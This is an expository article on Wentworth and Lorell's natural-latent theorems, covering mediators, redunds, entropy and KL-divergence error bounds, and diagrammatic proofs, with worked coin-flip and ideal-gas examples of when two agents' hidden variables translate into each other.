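# Uniqueness and translatability theorems for natural latents across agents

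## What question do these theorems answer?

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model that meets two conditions. Knowing its value makes separate parts of the observed world independent of one another, and each part is enough on its own to work out that value. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea in 2023 while studying why different minds might end up with the same concepts. They later proved that a natural latent in one agent's model can be recovered from the hidden variables of any other agent who makes the same predictions, provided those variables fully explain how the observed parts depend on each other. The results belong to probability and information theory, and include bounds on how badly the conclusion can fail when the conditions hold only approximately.

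Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning that each holds a probability distribution over what might happen and updates it on evidence. They assign about the same odds to anything observable. The May 2024 post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a toy example. Alice models a long run of numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a big, messy neural network. Alice's model contains a variable, the bias of the die, from which all her predictions follow. Nothing in Bob's network is labeled as the bias, and it is far from obvious that any combination of its many activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) corresponds to the die's bias.

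In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what must be true of Alice's hidden variable for her to be sure, without inspecting Bob's model, that her variable is a function of his. This would mean that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could compute the value of Alice's, though Bob's may also hold other information. The two agents must divide the world into the same chosen observables, X₁ and X₂, and assign them the same joint distribution, but they may disagree about everything else.

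### Quine's worry

Such a guarantee may not exist, because two models can agree on everything an experiment could check and still work quite differently inside. Wentworth and Lorell take this argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, citing his *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975). *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) reconstructs the thesis as roughly the claim that every scientific theory has a rival that has the same empirical consequences, logically contradicts it, and can't be dismissed as the same theory in other words. Quine left open whether this is true.

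The worry about Alice and Bob is narrower than Quine's thesis because it concerns only probability distributions. It is well founded, since two models can have different hidden variables and still make identical predictions (an example follows shortly). Statisticians know a version of the problem from factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measurements, such as scores on mental tests, with a few hidden factors. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats the factor model as a minimal stand-in for deep generative networks. He stresses that the factors remain partly indeterminate even if a statistician knows how many there are and has removed the freedom to rotate them.

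Philosophers also argue over when two empirically equivalent theories are rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* record John Norton's argument that one supposed pair of rivals is a single theory in two notations. For hidden variables, that dispute has a fairly clear resolution. If Alice's variable is a function of Bob's and Bob's is a function of Alice's, the two variables differ only in the labels of their values.

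But there is a good deal of evidence that minds do converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already narrowed down what a word could refer to. They also note that researchers find human-interpretable structure inside neural networks, and that engineers have successfully merged parts of different networks. This is reasonable evidence that shared concepts are common, but it gives no condition under which Alice could count on sharing a particular one. A general resemblance between two networks' representations is also weaker than one variable being a function of another.

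### Measuring dependence and uncertainty

The proofs use a few ideas from information theory. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. Heads-heavy coins land heads nine times in ten, and tails-heavy coins one time in ten. Someone draws a coin without looking and flips it twice. Call the flips X₁ and X₂, and the kind of coin Λ (capital lambda, the usual symbol for a hidden variable in this literature).

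Each flip alone comes up heads half the time, so if the flips were independent, two heads would have probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.41, because half the coins give two heads with probability 0.81 and the other half with probability 0.01. The flips are therefore dependent. But for a coin known to be heads-heavy, the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9, and the probability of every other outcome is also the product of the probabilities for each flip. The same is true for tails-heavy coins, so X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given Λ.

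Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine Y. The first flip of the unknown coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A flip of a coin known to be heads-heavy has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because it usually lands heads.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|Z), is the average uncertainty left about Y once Z is known. The second flip matches the first with probability 0.82, so seeing the first flip leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the second. Conditional entropy is zero exactly when Y is a function of Z.

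The drop from 1 bit to 0.680 bits is the mutual information between the flips, I(X₁;X₂) = 0.320 bits. In general, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and swapping Y and Z doesn't change the value. Conditional mutual information measures the same drop when a third variable is already known. For the bag of coins, I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0, which is another way of saying that the flips are independent given Λ.

Last comes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from the true distribution P:

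D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes that follow P with a code designed for Q. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the code assumes it is fair, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits per flip. If the coin is fair and the code assumes 90% heads, the divergence is 0.737 bits, so the order of the distributions matters. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is the special case where Q treats two variables as independent but otherwise matches P. For the two flips from the bag, it is 0.320 bits, as before. Wentworth and Lorell can therefore measure both a failure of independence and leftover uncertainty in bits, and add them together.

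The bag also provides an example of indeterminacy. Alice models the flips as above, with a hidden kind of coin. Bob's hidden variable is instead a copy of the first flip, which he takes to be fair, and he expects the second flip to match it with probability 0.82. Both agents give two heads a probability of 0.41, two tails 0.41, and each mixed result 0.09, so they would agree on every bet about a pair of flips. Yet Alice's concept does not translate into Bob's, because someone who knows the value of his hidden variable still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about hers, out of the original 1 bit.

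### Mediators, redunds and natural latents

A latent variable, or latent, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe. The December 2023 post *Natural Latents: The Math* defines a latent by the conditional distribution P(Λ|X), where X is all the observables together. In the bag example, the probability that the coin is heads-heavy is 0.988 given two heads and 0.5 given one head and one tail. Since Alice and Bob already agree on P(X), each only needs to add such a conditional distribution to specify how a latent relates to the observables.

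A latent Λ is a mediator over X₁, …, Xₙ when the observables are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Any information that two observables share has to pass through such a variable. The approximate version allows a mediation error of ε bits, meaning that the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of the latent and the observables and the one obtained by forcing this independence is at most ε:

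D( P(Λ, X) ‖ P(Λ) × P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ) ) ≤ ε

With two observables the left-hand side is just I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the dependence between them that the latent has failed to explain.

A latent Λ′ is a redund over the same observables when each of them alone is enough to determine it. There are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. The observables are small patches of the picture, and the colour can be determined from any one of them. The approximate version allows a redundancy error of up to ε bits, meaning H(Λ′|Xⱼ) ≤ ε for every j.

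The divergence in one definition and the entropy in the other are the same kind of quantity. To express that X determines Y, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two copies of Y and ask whether X mediates between them. The copies always agree, but a model in which X mediates between them would draw each copy separately from P(Y|X). The divergence between the true distribution and that model is the average of log₂ [P(y|x) / (P(y|x) × P(y|x))], which simplifies to the average of −log₂ P(y|x), or H(Y|X).

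In these theorems, "X approximately determines Y" means that H(Y|X) is small. The July 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* builds the theory on this definition and warns that it may or may not imply other senses of the phrase. For variables with finitely many values, it does imply that Y can be guessed reliably from X, because a standard inequality bounds the best guess's probability of error by half of H(Y|X), measured in bits.

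A natural latent is a latent that is both a mediator and a redund over the same observables, exactly or up to stated errors. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A constant is always a redund, since there is nothing to find out about it. A copy of X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with X₂. The kind of coin in the bag is a perfect mediator between two flips but a poor redund, with a redundancy error of 0.469 bits out of the variable's 1 bit of entropy.

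### Temperature as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. The observables are the low-level states of two chunks of the gas, down to the position and velocity of each molecule. The chunks are far apart, and each is tiny compared to the container but still holds an enormous number of molecules.

Temperature is very nearly a redund over the two chunks, because a measurement of either gives a precise estimate of it, and the two estimates almost always agree. It is also very nearly a mediator. Molecular motion is chaotic, so the details of one chunk get scrambled long before they could leave a usable trace in the other, and someone who knows the temperature learns next to nothing about one chunk from studying the other. (The December 2023 post uses pressure and temperature together. With the container and the quantity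 of gas fixed, temperature settles the pressure.)

The entropy condition makes sense only for temperature rounded to some reasonable precision, because no chunk determines it to infinitely many decimal places. How finely to round is a choice. The temperatures estimated from two chunks will occasionally fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, which is one source of redundancy error.

Other variables in the same gas satisfy only one of the two conditions. Whether the temperature exceeds 50°C is a redund, because either chunk reveals it. But it contains too little information to be a good mediator, since someone who knows only that the gas is above 50°C can still learn a lot about one chunk by measuring the other. The complete trajectory of all the gas between the chunks does make them independent, but it contains too much for anyone to reconstruct from either chunk. A temperature reading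 combined with the result of an unrelated die roll is also a mediator but not a redund, because neither chunk reveals the roll. The first theorem shows that a mediator always contains whatever a redund contains.

### When a natural latent exists

Many distributions have no natural latent. In the exact case with two observables, the redundancy condition requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. This means some feature of the first observable always equals some feature of the second, which Wentworth and Lorell call a deterministic constraint between X₁ and X₂. The mediation condition then requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the value of that shared feature. Conversely, if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them, that value is both a redund and a mediator. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only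 if there is such a constraint.

The condition has a simple look on paper. Suppose a fair toss decides whether two people pick their numbers from {1, 2} or from {3, 4}, and each then picks at random without consulting the other. The joint probabilities are these:

| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
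| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The table splits into two blocks, with zeros everywhere else. You can tell which block the pair is in from either number, and within a block the numbers are independent. The block label ("low" or "high") is the natural latent.

In physical systems the constraint is often a conserved quantity. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. In their example, the chain runs until its state gives no information about the starting state except for some component that stays fixed. That component can be determined from either the starting state or the final state, and the two states are roughly independent given it.

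Two flips of one coin of unknown bias fail the test, so they have no exact natural latent. For the coins in the bag, all four outcomes have positive probability. Because heads–heads and heads–tails can both happen, f₂ must take the same value on heads as on tails, and by the same argument so must f₁. The only constraint is therefore a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the flips dependent.

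The example still has no natural latent if we allow some error. The kind of coin has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits. A copy of the first flip has a redundancy error of 0.680 bits, because the second flip predicts the first poorly. A constant has a mediation error of 0.320 bits, which is all the dependence between the flips. *Natural Latents* gives the intuition using a coin whose bias could be anything, where two flips are too little data to identify the bias that mediates between them. That version also shows that a small error in bits can be misleading. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a constant latent has a mediation error of only 0.08 bits, but that is all the dependence between the flips, so the constant explains none of it.

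Now suppose X₁ and X₂ are each a batch of five flips of the coin from the bag. The kind of coin is still a perfect mediator, and its redundancy error drops from 0.469 bits to about 0.043, which makes it a decent approximate natural latent. Longer batches bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

It remains approximate, however long the batches are. Exact natural latents depend on some outcomes being impossible, like the empty corners of the table above. If every combination of values has some positive probability, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent to begin with, and then the latent is the useless constant. Real systems rarely rule anything out completely, so Wentworth and Lorell expect nearly all the interesting cases to be approximate. A version of the theorems without error bounds would apply to almost none of them.

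### How the results developed

Wentworth and Lorell changed the definitions over the two years in which they worked the theory out, and the older posts use some of the same words for weaker conditions. *Natural Latents*, the December 2023 post, grew out of an attempt to simplify earlier results on "natural abstraction", the idea that the structure of the world pushes different minds towards the same high-level concepts. Those results did not work well with approximation. The post's second condition, then called "insensitivity", required only that X₁ and X₂ give the same information about the latent, not that either determine its value. Latents defined this way became known as stochastic natural latents. The July 2024 post on deterministic natural latents replaced the condition with the entropy version, which gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

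The December 2023 post also stated a converse, with a one-line proof: a mediator whose information about the observables is contained in every other mediator must be a natural latent. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, posted in October 2024, makes this converse its main argument. It considers two agents studying the same spreadsheet and derives the natural latent conditions from the requirement that translation between them be guaranteed. This is arguably the best case for the definition, and the post describes it as one of the earliest motivations for the work on natural latents.

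*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), the first formal paper, combined the guarantee and its converse in a single theorem. Wentworth and Lorell wrote it for the proceedings of Iliad, a conference on the mathematics of AI alignment, and dated it 17 March 2025. The theorem covers any number of observables and requires only weak redundancy, meaning that the latent can still be recovered after any one observable is removed. In exchange, it needs an extra assumption about how the two agents' latents relate to each other, and it guarantees only that Bob's latent, plus some independent noise, will reproduce Alice's.

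The forum post that accompanied the next version, again titled *Natural Latents*, calls the Iliad paper "mediocre" and blames the stochastic definition for a confusing caveat throughout. The September 2025 paper, posted on arXiv, drops the caveat. It adopts strong redundancy, under which each observable alone reveals the latent, and concludes that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. The switch had seemed safe because a proof from the previous month, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, appeared to show that the stricter definition lost no generality. That proof contained an invalid step, and a replacement arrived only in August 2026. The September 2025 theorems do not rely on either proof, but the proofs affect how many real cases the theorems cover.

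## Why does a latent that explains a correlation determine what both sides reveal?

Anyone who knows the temperature of a gas also knows whether it is above 50°C. Temperature is (very nearly) a mediator between two distant chunks of the gas, and "above 50°C" is a redund over the same chunks. Wentworth and Lorell prove the general rule that a mediator always determines a redund over the same observables. This is Theorem 1 ("Mediator Determines Redund") of their September 2025 paper, and the paper's other theorems follow from it in a few lines.

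The theorem concerns observables X₁, …, Xₙ and two latents, Λ and Λ′. Suppose that the observables are independent given Λ, and that each observable alone determines Λ′. Then Λ determines Λ′.

Neither latent has to be natural. Λ can contain any amount of irrelevant detail, like the full trajectory of the gas between the chunks, and Λ′ can contain almost nothing. The theorem also assumes nothing about how the two latents relate to each other, unlike the earlier version for stochastic latents.

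Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that information can get from X₁ to X₂ only through Λ. Both observables reveal Λ′, so information about Λ′ must have gone through Λ too. Suppose someone knew Λ but was still unsure about Λ′. Looking at X₁ would tell them Λ′, and therefore something new about X₂, because X₂ reveals the same Λ′. The two observables would then still be correlated given Λ, so Λ would not be a mediator.

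"Going through" is a metaphor for conditional independence and doesn't imply causation. A copy of X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂ because they are independent given the copy, even though it doesn't sit physically between them.

### The exact proof

Two observables are enough for the proof. By the redundancy condition there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Pick any value λ of the mediator and any value v of the redund, and let p be the probability that Λ′ = v given Λ = λ. Since Λ′ equals v exactly when f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal v,

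p = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = p × p

By the mediation condition, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ = λ, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂ given λ. Λ′ can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so the probability that both computations give a particular value is the product of two equal probabilities. Since the two computations always agree, this product is also the probability that Λ′ takes that value. That probability therefore equals its own square, so it must be 0 or 1. The probabilities of all the possible values of Λ′ add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. Each λ therefore determines a single value of Λ′, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

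The earlier table of two people picking numbers illustrates the proof. Its block label ("low" for 1 and 2, "high" for 3 and 4) is a redund. Suppose a latent has a value λ that makes the low block 99% likely. Someone who knows λ expects X₂ to be 1 or 2 with probability 0.99. Seeing that X₁ is 1 raises that probability to 1. X₁ therefore provides information about X₂ that λ does not, so this latent isn't a mediator.

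But the latent comes close to mediating between X₁ and X₂. If each of its values makes one block 99% likely, and the two numbers are otherwise independent, then the dependence left between X₁ and X₂ and the uncertainty left about the block are both 0.081 bits. In this case a small failure of mediation allows an equally small failure of determination, and the approximate theorem extends that to latents in general.

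### The approximate proof in entropies

The approximate version is a single inequality:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

On the left is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. On the right are the mediation error of Λ and the redundancy errors of Λ′ for each observable. The proof takes only a few standard facts about entropy. It starts by dividing the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave, which is just the definition of conditional mutual information:

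H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), which is one of the redundancy errors, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average ("conditioning reduces entropy").

The remaining term, I(Λ′;X₁|Λ), is the information that X₁ provides about Λ′ to someone who already knows Λ. X₁ provides at least as much information about the pair (Λ′, X₂) as it does about Λ′ alone, since mutual information can't fall when one of its arguments gains a variable. The chain rule for mutual information then divides the information about the pair in two:

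I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ)

Here I(X₂;X₁|Λ) is the mediation error. For the other piece, mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, and conditioning reduces entropy once more:

I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X₂,Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X₂)

Adding up the pieces gives the inequality. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and both redundancy errors are at most ε_red, it becomes the bound that Wentworth and Lorell use:

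H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

When all the errors are zero, H(Λ′|Λ) is zero and the exact theorem comes back.

The bag of coins shows how much the size of the errors matters. Bob's copy of the first flip is an exact mediator, and Alice's kind of coin has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits for each flip, so the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.938 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Her latent has only 1 bit of entropy, so this bound is barely useful. With five flips in each batch, the redundancy errors fall to 0.043 bits each and the bound to 0.086 bits. If Bob's latent is a copy of the first batch, the actual uncertainty is 0.043 bits, half the bound.

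A better proof couldn't remove the factor of 2 without further assumptions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coins, each so heavily biased that its entropy is a small number δ. Because the coins are independent, a constant Λ is an exact mediator. Let Λ′ be the pair (X₁, X₂). Given either coin, only the other is unknown, so both redundancy errors are δ. Λ gives no information about the coins, so H(Λ′|Λ) is the full entropy of the pair, 2δ, which equals the bound. The coefficient of the mediation error can't be reduced either, because the mediation error and the remaining uncertainty were equal in the example of the 99% latent.

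The proof needs only two observables, so when there are more, you can choose whichever pair gives the smallest errors. The mediation error for n observables is their conditional total correlation, the sum of their separate entropies given Λ minus their joint entropy given Λ, as in the post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*. Leaving out observables never increases this error, so a latent that mediates well among a hundred variables mediates at least as well between any two of them.

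An observable can also be a group of measurements, like the batches of five flips. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping in general (splitting 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two halves, for instance) because it typically gives much better error bounds than treating every roll as a separate observable. But the conclusion then depends on what can be learned from a large batch, and an agent may never see a batch that large.

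### The same proof in diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with pictures. The method comes from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, a prelude to the December 2023 post on natural latents. A Bayes net is a diagram with one node per variable and arrows between them, with no loops. Each variable contributes one factor to a product: its probability given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. The mediation diagram, for instance, is

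X₁ ← Λ → X₂

and its product is P(Λ) × P(X₁|Λ) × P(X₂|Λ).

This method starts with an existing distribution and treats a diagram as a property that the distribution may or may not have, whereas people normally use such diagrams to build a distribution. A distribution satisfies a diagram if it equals the diagram's product, and satisfies it to within ε if the KL divergence from the true distribution to the product is at most ε bits. A proof starts with diagrams that the distribution satisfies and derives new ones.

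The arrows don't have to follow causes. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* uses the example of a widget on an assembly line, where an error at one step can cause errors at the next. The obvious diagram runs from step 1 to step 4, but one that starts at step 3 and runs backwards to steps 2 and 1, and forwards to step 4, is equally correct and has the same approximation error. You could simulate the line by sampling the state at step 3 first and then working out what probably came before it.

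A diagram constrains a distribution only through its missing arrows, so an arrow doesn't have to represent real dependence. If all the variables are mutually independent, for example, the distribution satisfies every diagram over them.

The earlier definition of "X determines Y" uses two copies of Y, so it can be drawn as the diagram Y ← X → Y, which holds to within H(Y|X) bits. Redundancy is then the diagram Λ′ ← Xⱼ → Λ′ for every observable Xⱼ, and the theorem's conclusion is Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′.

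The key step is the Dangly Bit Lemma. Suppose any diagram that includes X holds to within ε′ bits, and X determines Y to within ε bits. Then you can add a copy of Y (the "dangly bit") as a child of X, and the enlarged diagram holds to within ε′ + ε bits.

To prove the lemma, let Z be all the other variables in the diagram, and Q(X,Z) the product that the original diagram stands for. The enlarged diagram stands for Q(X,Z) × P(Y|X). By the chain rule for KL divergence, its error is

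D(P(X,Z) ‖ Q(X,Z)) + I(Y;Z|X)

The divergence is the old error, which is at most ε′. The mutual information is the error added by assuming that Y depends only on X. It can't exceed H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known, and H(Y|X) is at most ε.

The theorem follows from applying the lemma twice, once for each branch of the mediation diagram. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors of X₁ and X₂.

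| Step | Diagram | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Start with mediation | X₁ ← Λ → X₂ | ε_med |
| Hang Λ′ from X₁ | Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ | ε_med + ε₁ |
| Hang Λ′ from X₂ | Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → Λ′ | ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂ |
| Drop the observables | Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′ | ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂ |

We can drop the observables X₁ and X₂ and keep the same error bound. In the long diagram, the only route from one copy of Λ′ to the other runs through Λ, so the product for that diagram makes the copies independent given Λ. Dropping X₁ and X₂ can't increase the divergence between the true distribution and this product. The remaining distribution is therefore within the stated error of the true one, and Λ mediates exactly between the copies in it.

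The rest follows from Wentworth and Lorell's transfer rule. If P is within ε bits of some distribution that factors according to a diagram, then P satisfies the diagram to within ε, because among all distributions that factor this way, the one built from P's own conditional probabilities is closest to P. The final diagram has error H(Λ′|Λ), so the table ends with the same inequality as the entropy proof.

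The errors add because KL divergence splits into one term per variable. When the variables are listed with parents before children, each term measures how much that variable depends on the variables before it, beyond what its parents account for. Adding a new variable to the end of the list adds one term and leaves the earlier terms unchanged.

This also means that errors can add up. Under the joint independence rule in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, if each of n dice shares at most ε bits of information with all the rest, the dice are jointly independent to within nε bits. With a thousand dice, the total error may be large even if the error per die is tiny.

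Some of the rules give looser error bounds than necessary. The "Frankenstein" rule applies when a distribution satisfies several diagrams whose arrows are all compatible with one ordering of the variables. You can then build a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from any of the originals. The simple bound on the new diagram's error is the sum of the originals' total errors, including errors from arrows the new diagram doesn't use. The post also gives a tighter bound that counts each variable's error only in the diagram that supplied its arrows, but to apply it you have to know how each diagram's total error divides among the variables.

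### What each proof is good for

The entropy proof is the better place to start for Theorem 1 on its own, because it is a few lines long and a reader can check each line against a textbook. A version of it also works for individual strings of data, without probabilities over the latents, because Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a given string) obeys the same inequalities up to small correction terms.

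The diagrams are more useful when there are many variables with some structure among them. The rules in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* include one for joining a model of a control system to a model of its environment along the sensors and actuators they share, which would be tedious to write out in entropies. The rules also make approximation almost automatic, because you prove the exact result by manipulating diagrams and then add up the error at each step. The post's main worked example, an early result related to Theorem 1, was the application that motivated the rules.

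A false step can look obvious in a picture. The original post included an incorrect rule that allowed reordering any group of variables that all have arrows between them, as long as no loop appeared. In the chain A → B → C, the variables B and C form such a group, and reversing the arrow between them gives A → B ← C. The new diagram makes A and C independent, but the original chain does not. According to a correction to the post, the rule still holds when no arrows enter the group from outside, which was enough for the worked example. The 2025 paper uses and proves a single, more careful rule. If every distribution that exactly satisfies one diagram also exactly satisfies a second, then moving from the first to the second never increases the error.

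Both proofs rely on the chain rule for entropy or for KL divergence. Measuring errors in another way, such as by the largest difference in the probability of any event, would require reworking the steps and might not give such a simple sum.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin and thinks its bias Λ (the probability of heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times to get X₁ and records the median of those flips as the redund Λ′, which is 1 if most were heads and 0 if most were tails. Then she flips it another 1,000 times to get X₂.

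The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ′|X₁) is also zero. The second batch usually has the same median as the first, but if the coin is close to fair, one batch may come out mostly heads and the other mostly tails.

Wentworth and Lorell compute H(Λ′|X₂) using only the number of heads in each batch, because nothing else about the flips matters. Each number runs from 0 to 1,000, giving about a million combinations, which a short script can sum over. The script counts an exact tie as heads and gives 0.058 bits. They check this with a rough estimate. 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and a uniformly chosen bias falls that close to one half about 6% of the time. In those cases the median is nearly a fair coin flip, with about 1 bit of entropy, so the estimate is roughly 0.06 bits.

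Wentworth and Lorell put ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058 into the general bound and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This counts the second batch's redundancy error twice, although the first batch has no error. Keeping the two batches' redundancy errors separate gives a bound of 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. They leave this improvement as an exercise.

They do not calculate the true value of H(Λ′|Λ), but a normal approximation gives it fairly easily. For a bias b near one half, the share of heads in 1,000 flips is roughly normal with mean b and standard deviation √(0.25/1000) = 0.0158. The probability that the median is 1 is then Φ((b − 0.5)/0.0158), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Averaging over all biases gives

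H(Λ′|Λ) ≈ 0.0158 × ∫ h(Φ(t)) dt ≈ 0.0158 × 2.61 ≈ 0.041 bits

The same approximation explains why 0.058 is too high. Someone who knows the bias faces only the random variation in the first batch, while someone who has seen only the second batch must also estimate the bias from it, which adds an error with the same standard deviation. The combined standard deviation and the entropy are both larger by a factor of √2, which gives 0.041 × √2 ≈ 0.058 bits and matches the script.

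A few hundredths of a bit are hard to interpret, so the table below also gives the corresponding chance of a wrong guess for each figure. For the two bounds, this chance comes from the rule that the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy. For the estimate, it comes directly from the normal approximation.

| | Uncertainty about the median, given the bias | Chance of guessing the median wrongly |
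|---|---|---|
| Wentworth and Lorell's bound | at most 0.12 bits | at most 6% |
| Bound with separate redundancy errors | at most 0.058 bits | at most 2.9% |
| Normal approximation to the true value | 0.041 bits | 1.3% |

The published bound is nearly three times the true value but still informative, because the median has a full bit of entropy when the bias is unknown. However, this example is about as favourable as possible, because the mediation is exact and the observables are two large batches of data about a single number.

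The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Carol's median is a single bit, and learning that it is 1 tells her little more than that the bias is probably above one half. She still wouldn't know whether the coin lands heads 60% of the time or 95%, and the second batch would still be correlated with the first. To recover the bias from the median, she would need the median to be a mediator and the bias a redund.

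## Why are two natural latents over the same observables nearly the same?

If two latents over the same observables are both natural, Theorem 1 applies in both directions, so each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell derive this as a corollary, along with two facts about any single natural latent.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

Let Λ be a natural latent. Because Λ is a redund, every mediator over the same observables determines it, and so contains all the information in Λ. Λ is also a mediator, so it is the smallest one. Wentworth and Lorell call this property minimality.

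Λ is also the largest redund over these observables, a property called maximality. It is itself a redund, and because it is a mediator, it determines every other redund.

In the gas, the full trajectory between the two chunks determines the temperature, which determines whether the gas is above 50°C. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die in the same two ways, using two runs of a thousand rolls each. The bias is the smallest summary of everything in one run that helps predict the other, and the largest piece of information that someone could work out from either run alone.

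Now suppose that Alice's latent Λᴬ and Bob's latent Λᴮ are both approximately natural over X₁ and X₂. Theorem 1 gives two bounds:

H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λᴮ) + H(Λᴬ|X₁) + H(Λᴬ|X₂)

H(Λᴮ|Λᴬ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λᴬ) + H(Λᴮ|X₁) + H(Λᴮ|X₂)

The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's depends on his mediation error and her redundancy errors. His mediation error limits how much shared information his latent could be missing, and her redundancy errors limit how much unshared information hers could contain. Alice's mediation error matters only for recovering Bob's latent from hers, which also depends on his redundancy errors.

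In the bag of coins example, the observables are two batches of five flips of the same coin. Alice's latent is the kind of coin, and Bob's is whether most of the flips in the first batch were heads.

| Bits | Alice: kind of coin | Bob: majority of first batch |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation error | 0 | 0.025 |
| Redundancy error, first batch | 0.043 | 0 |
| Redundancy error, second batch | 0.043 | 0.108 |
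| Bound on uncertainty about this latent, given the other | 0.111 | 0.108 |
| Actual uncertainty | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Alice's bound of 0.111 bits is Bob's mediation error plus her own two redundancy errors. Her latent is a hidden fact about the coin and his is a count of flips, but the two latents agree 99.1% of the time.

### Comparing latents from two models

This argument has a gap. Alice's model contains X and Λᴬ, and Bob's contains X and Λᴮ. Neither contains both latents, so neither gives a value for H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ).

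Wentworth and Lorell discuss the problem in the March 2025 version of their paper, under the heading "Under Which Model?". Bob can add Alice's latent to his own model by copying her P(Λᴬ|X), but this doesn't determine how the two latents are related given X. For example, if both agents use the kind of coin as their latent, they could be using the same variable, or two variables that each have the right relationship to the flips but sometimes differ.

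The March version removed this freedom by assuming the latents are independent given X. It needed the assumption because its latents could contain random noise that the observables don't fix. If X determines Alice's latent Λᴬ exactly, the assumption holds automatically, because Λᴮ adds no information about Λᴬ once X is known.

With the entropy definition of redundancy, the bounds don't need the assumption even in the approximate case. Alice can calculate H(Λᴬ|X₁) and H(Λᴬ|X₂) from her own model, and Bob can calculate I(X₁;X₂|Λᴮ) from his. Every step in the entropy proof is an inequality that holds for all joint distributions, so the bounds hold for any distribution over X, Λᴬ and Λᴮ that matches Alice's model when we ignore Λᴮ and Bob's when we ignore Λᴬ.

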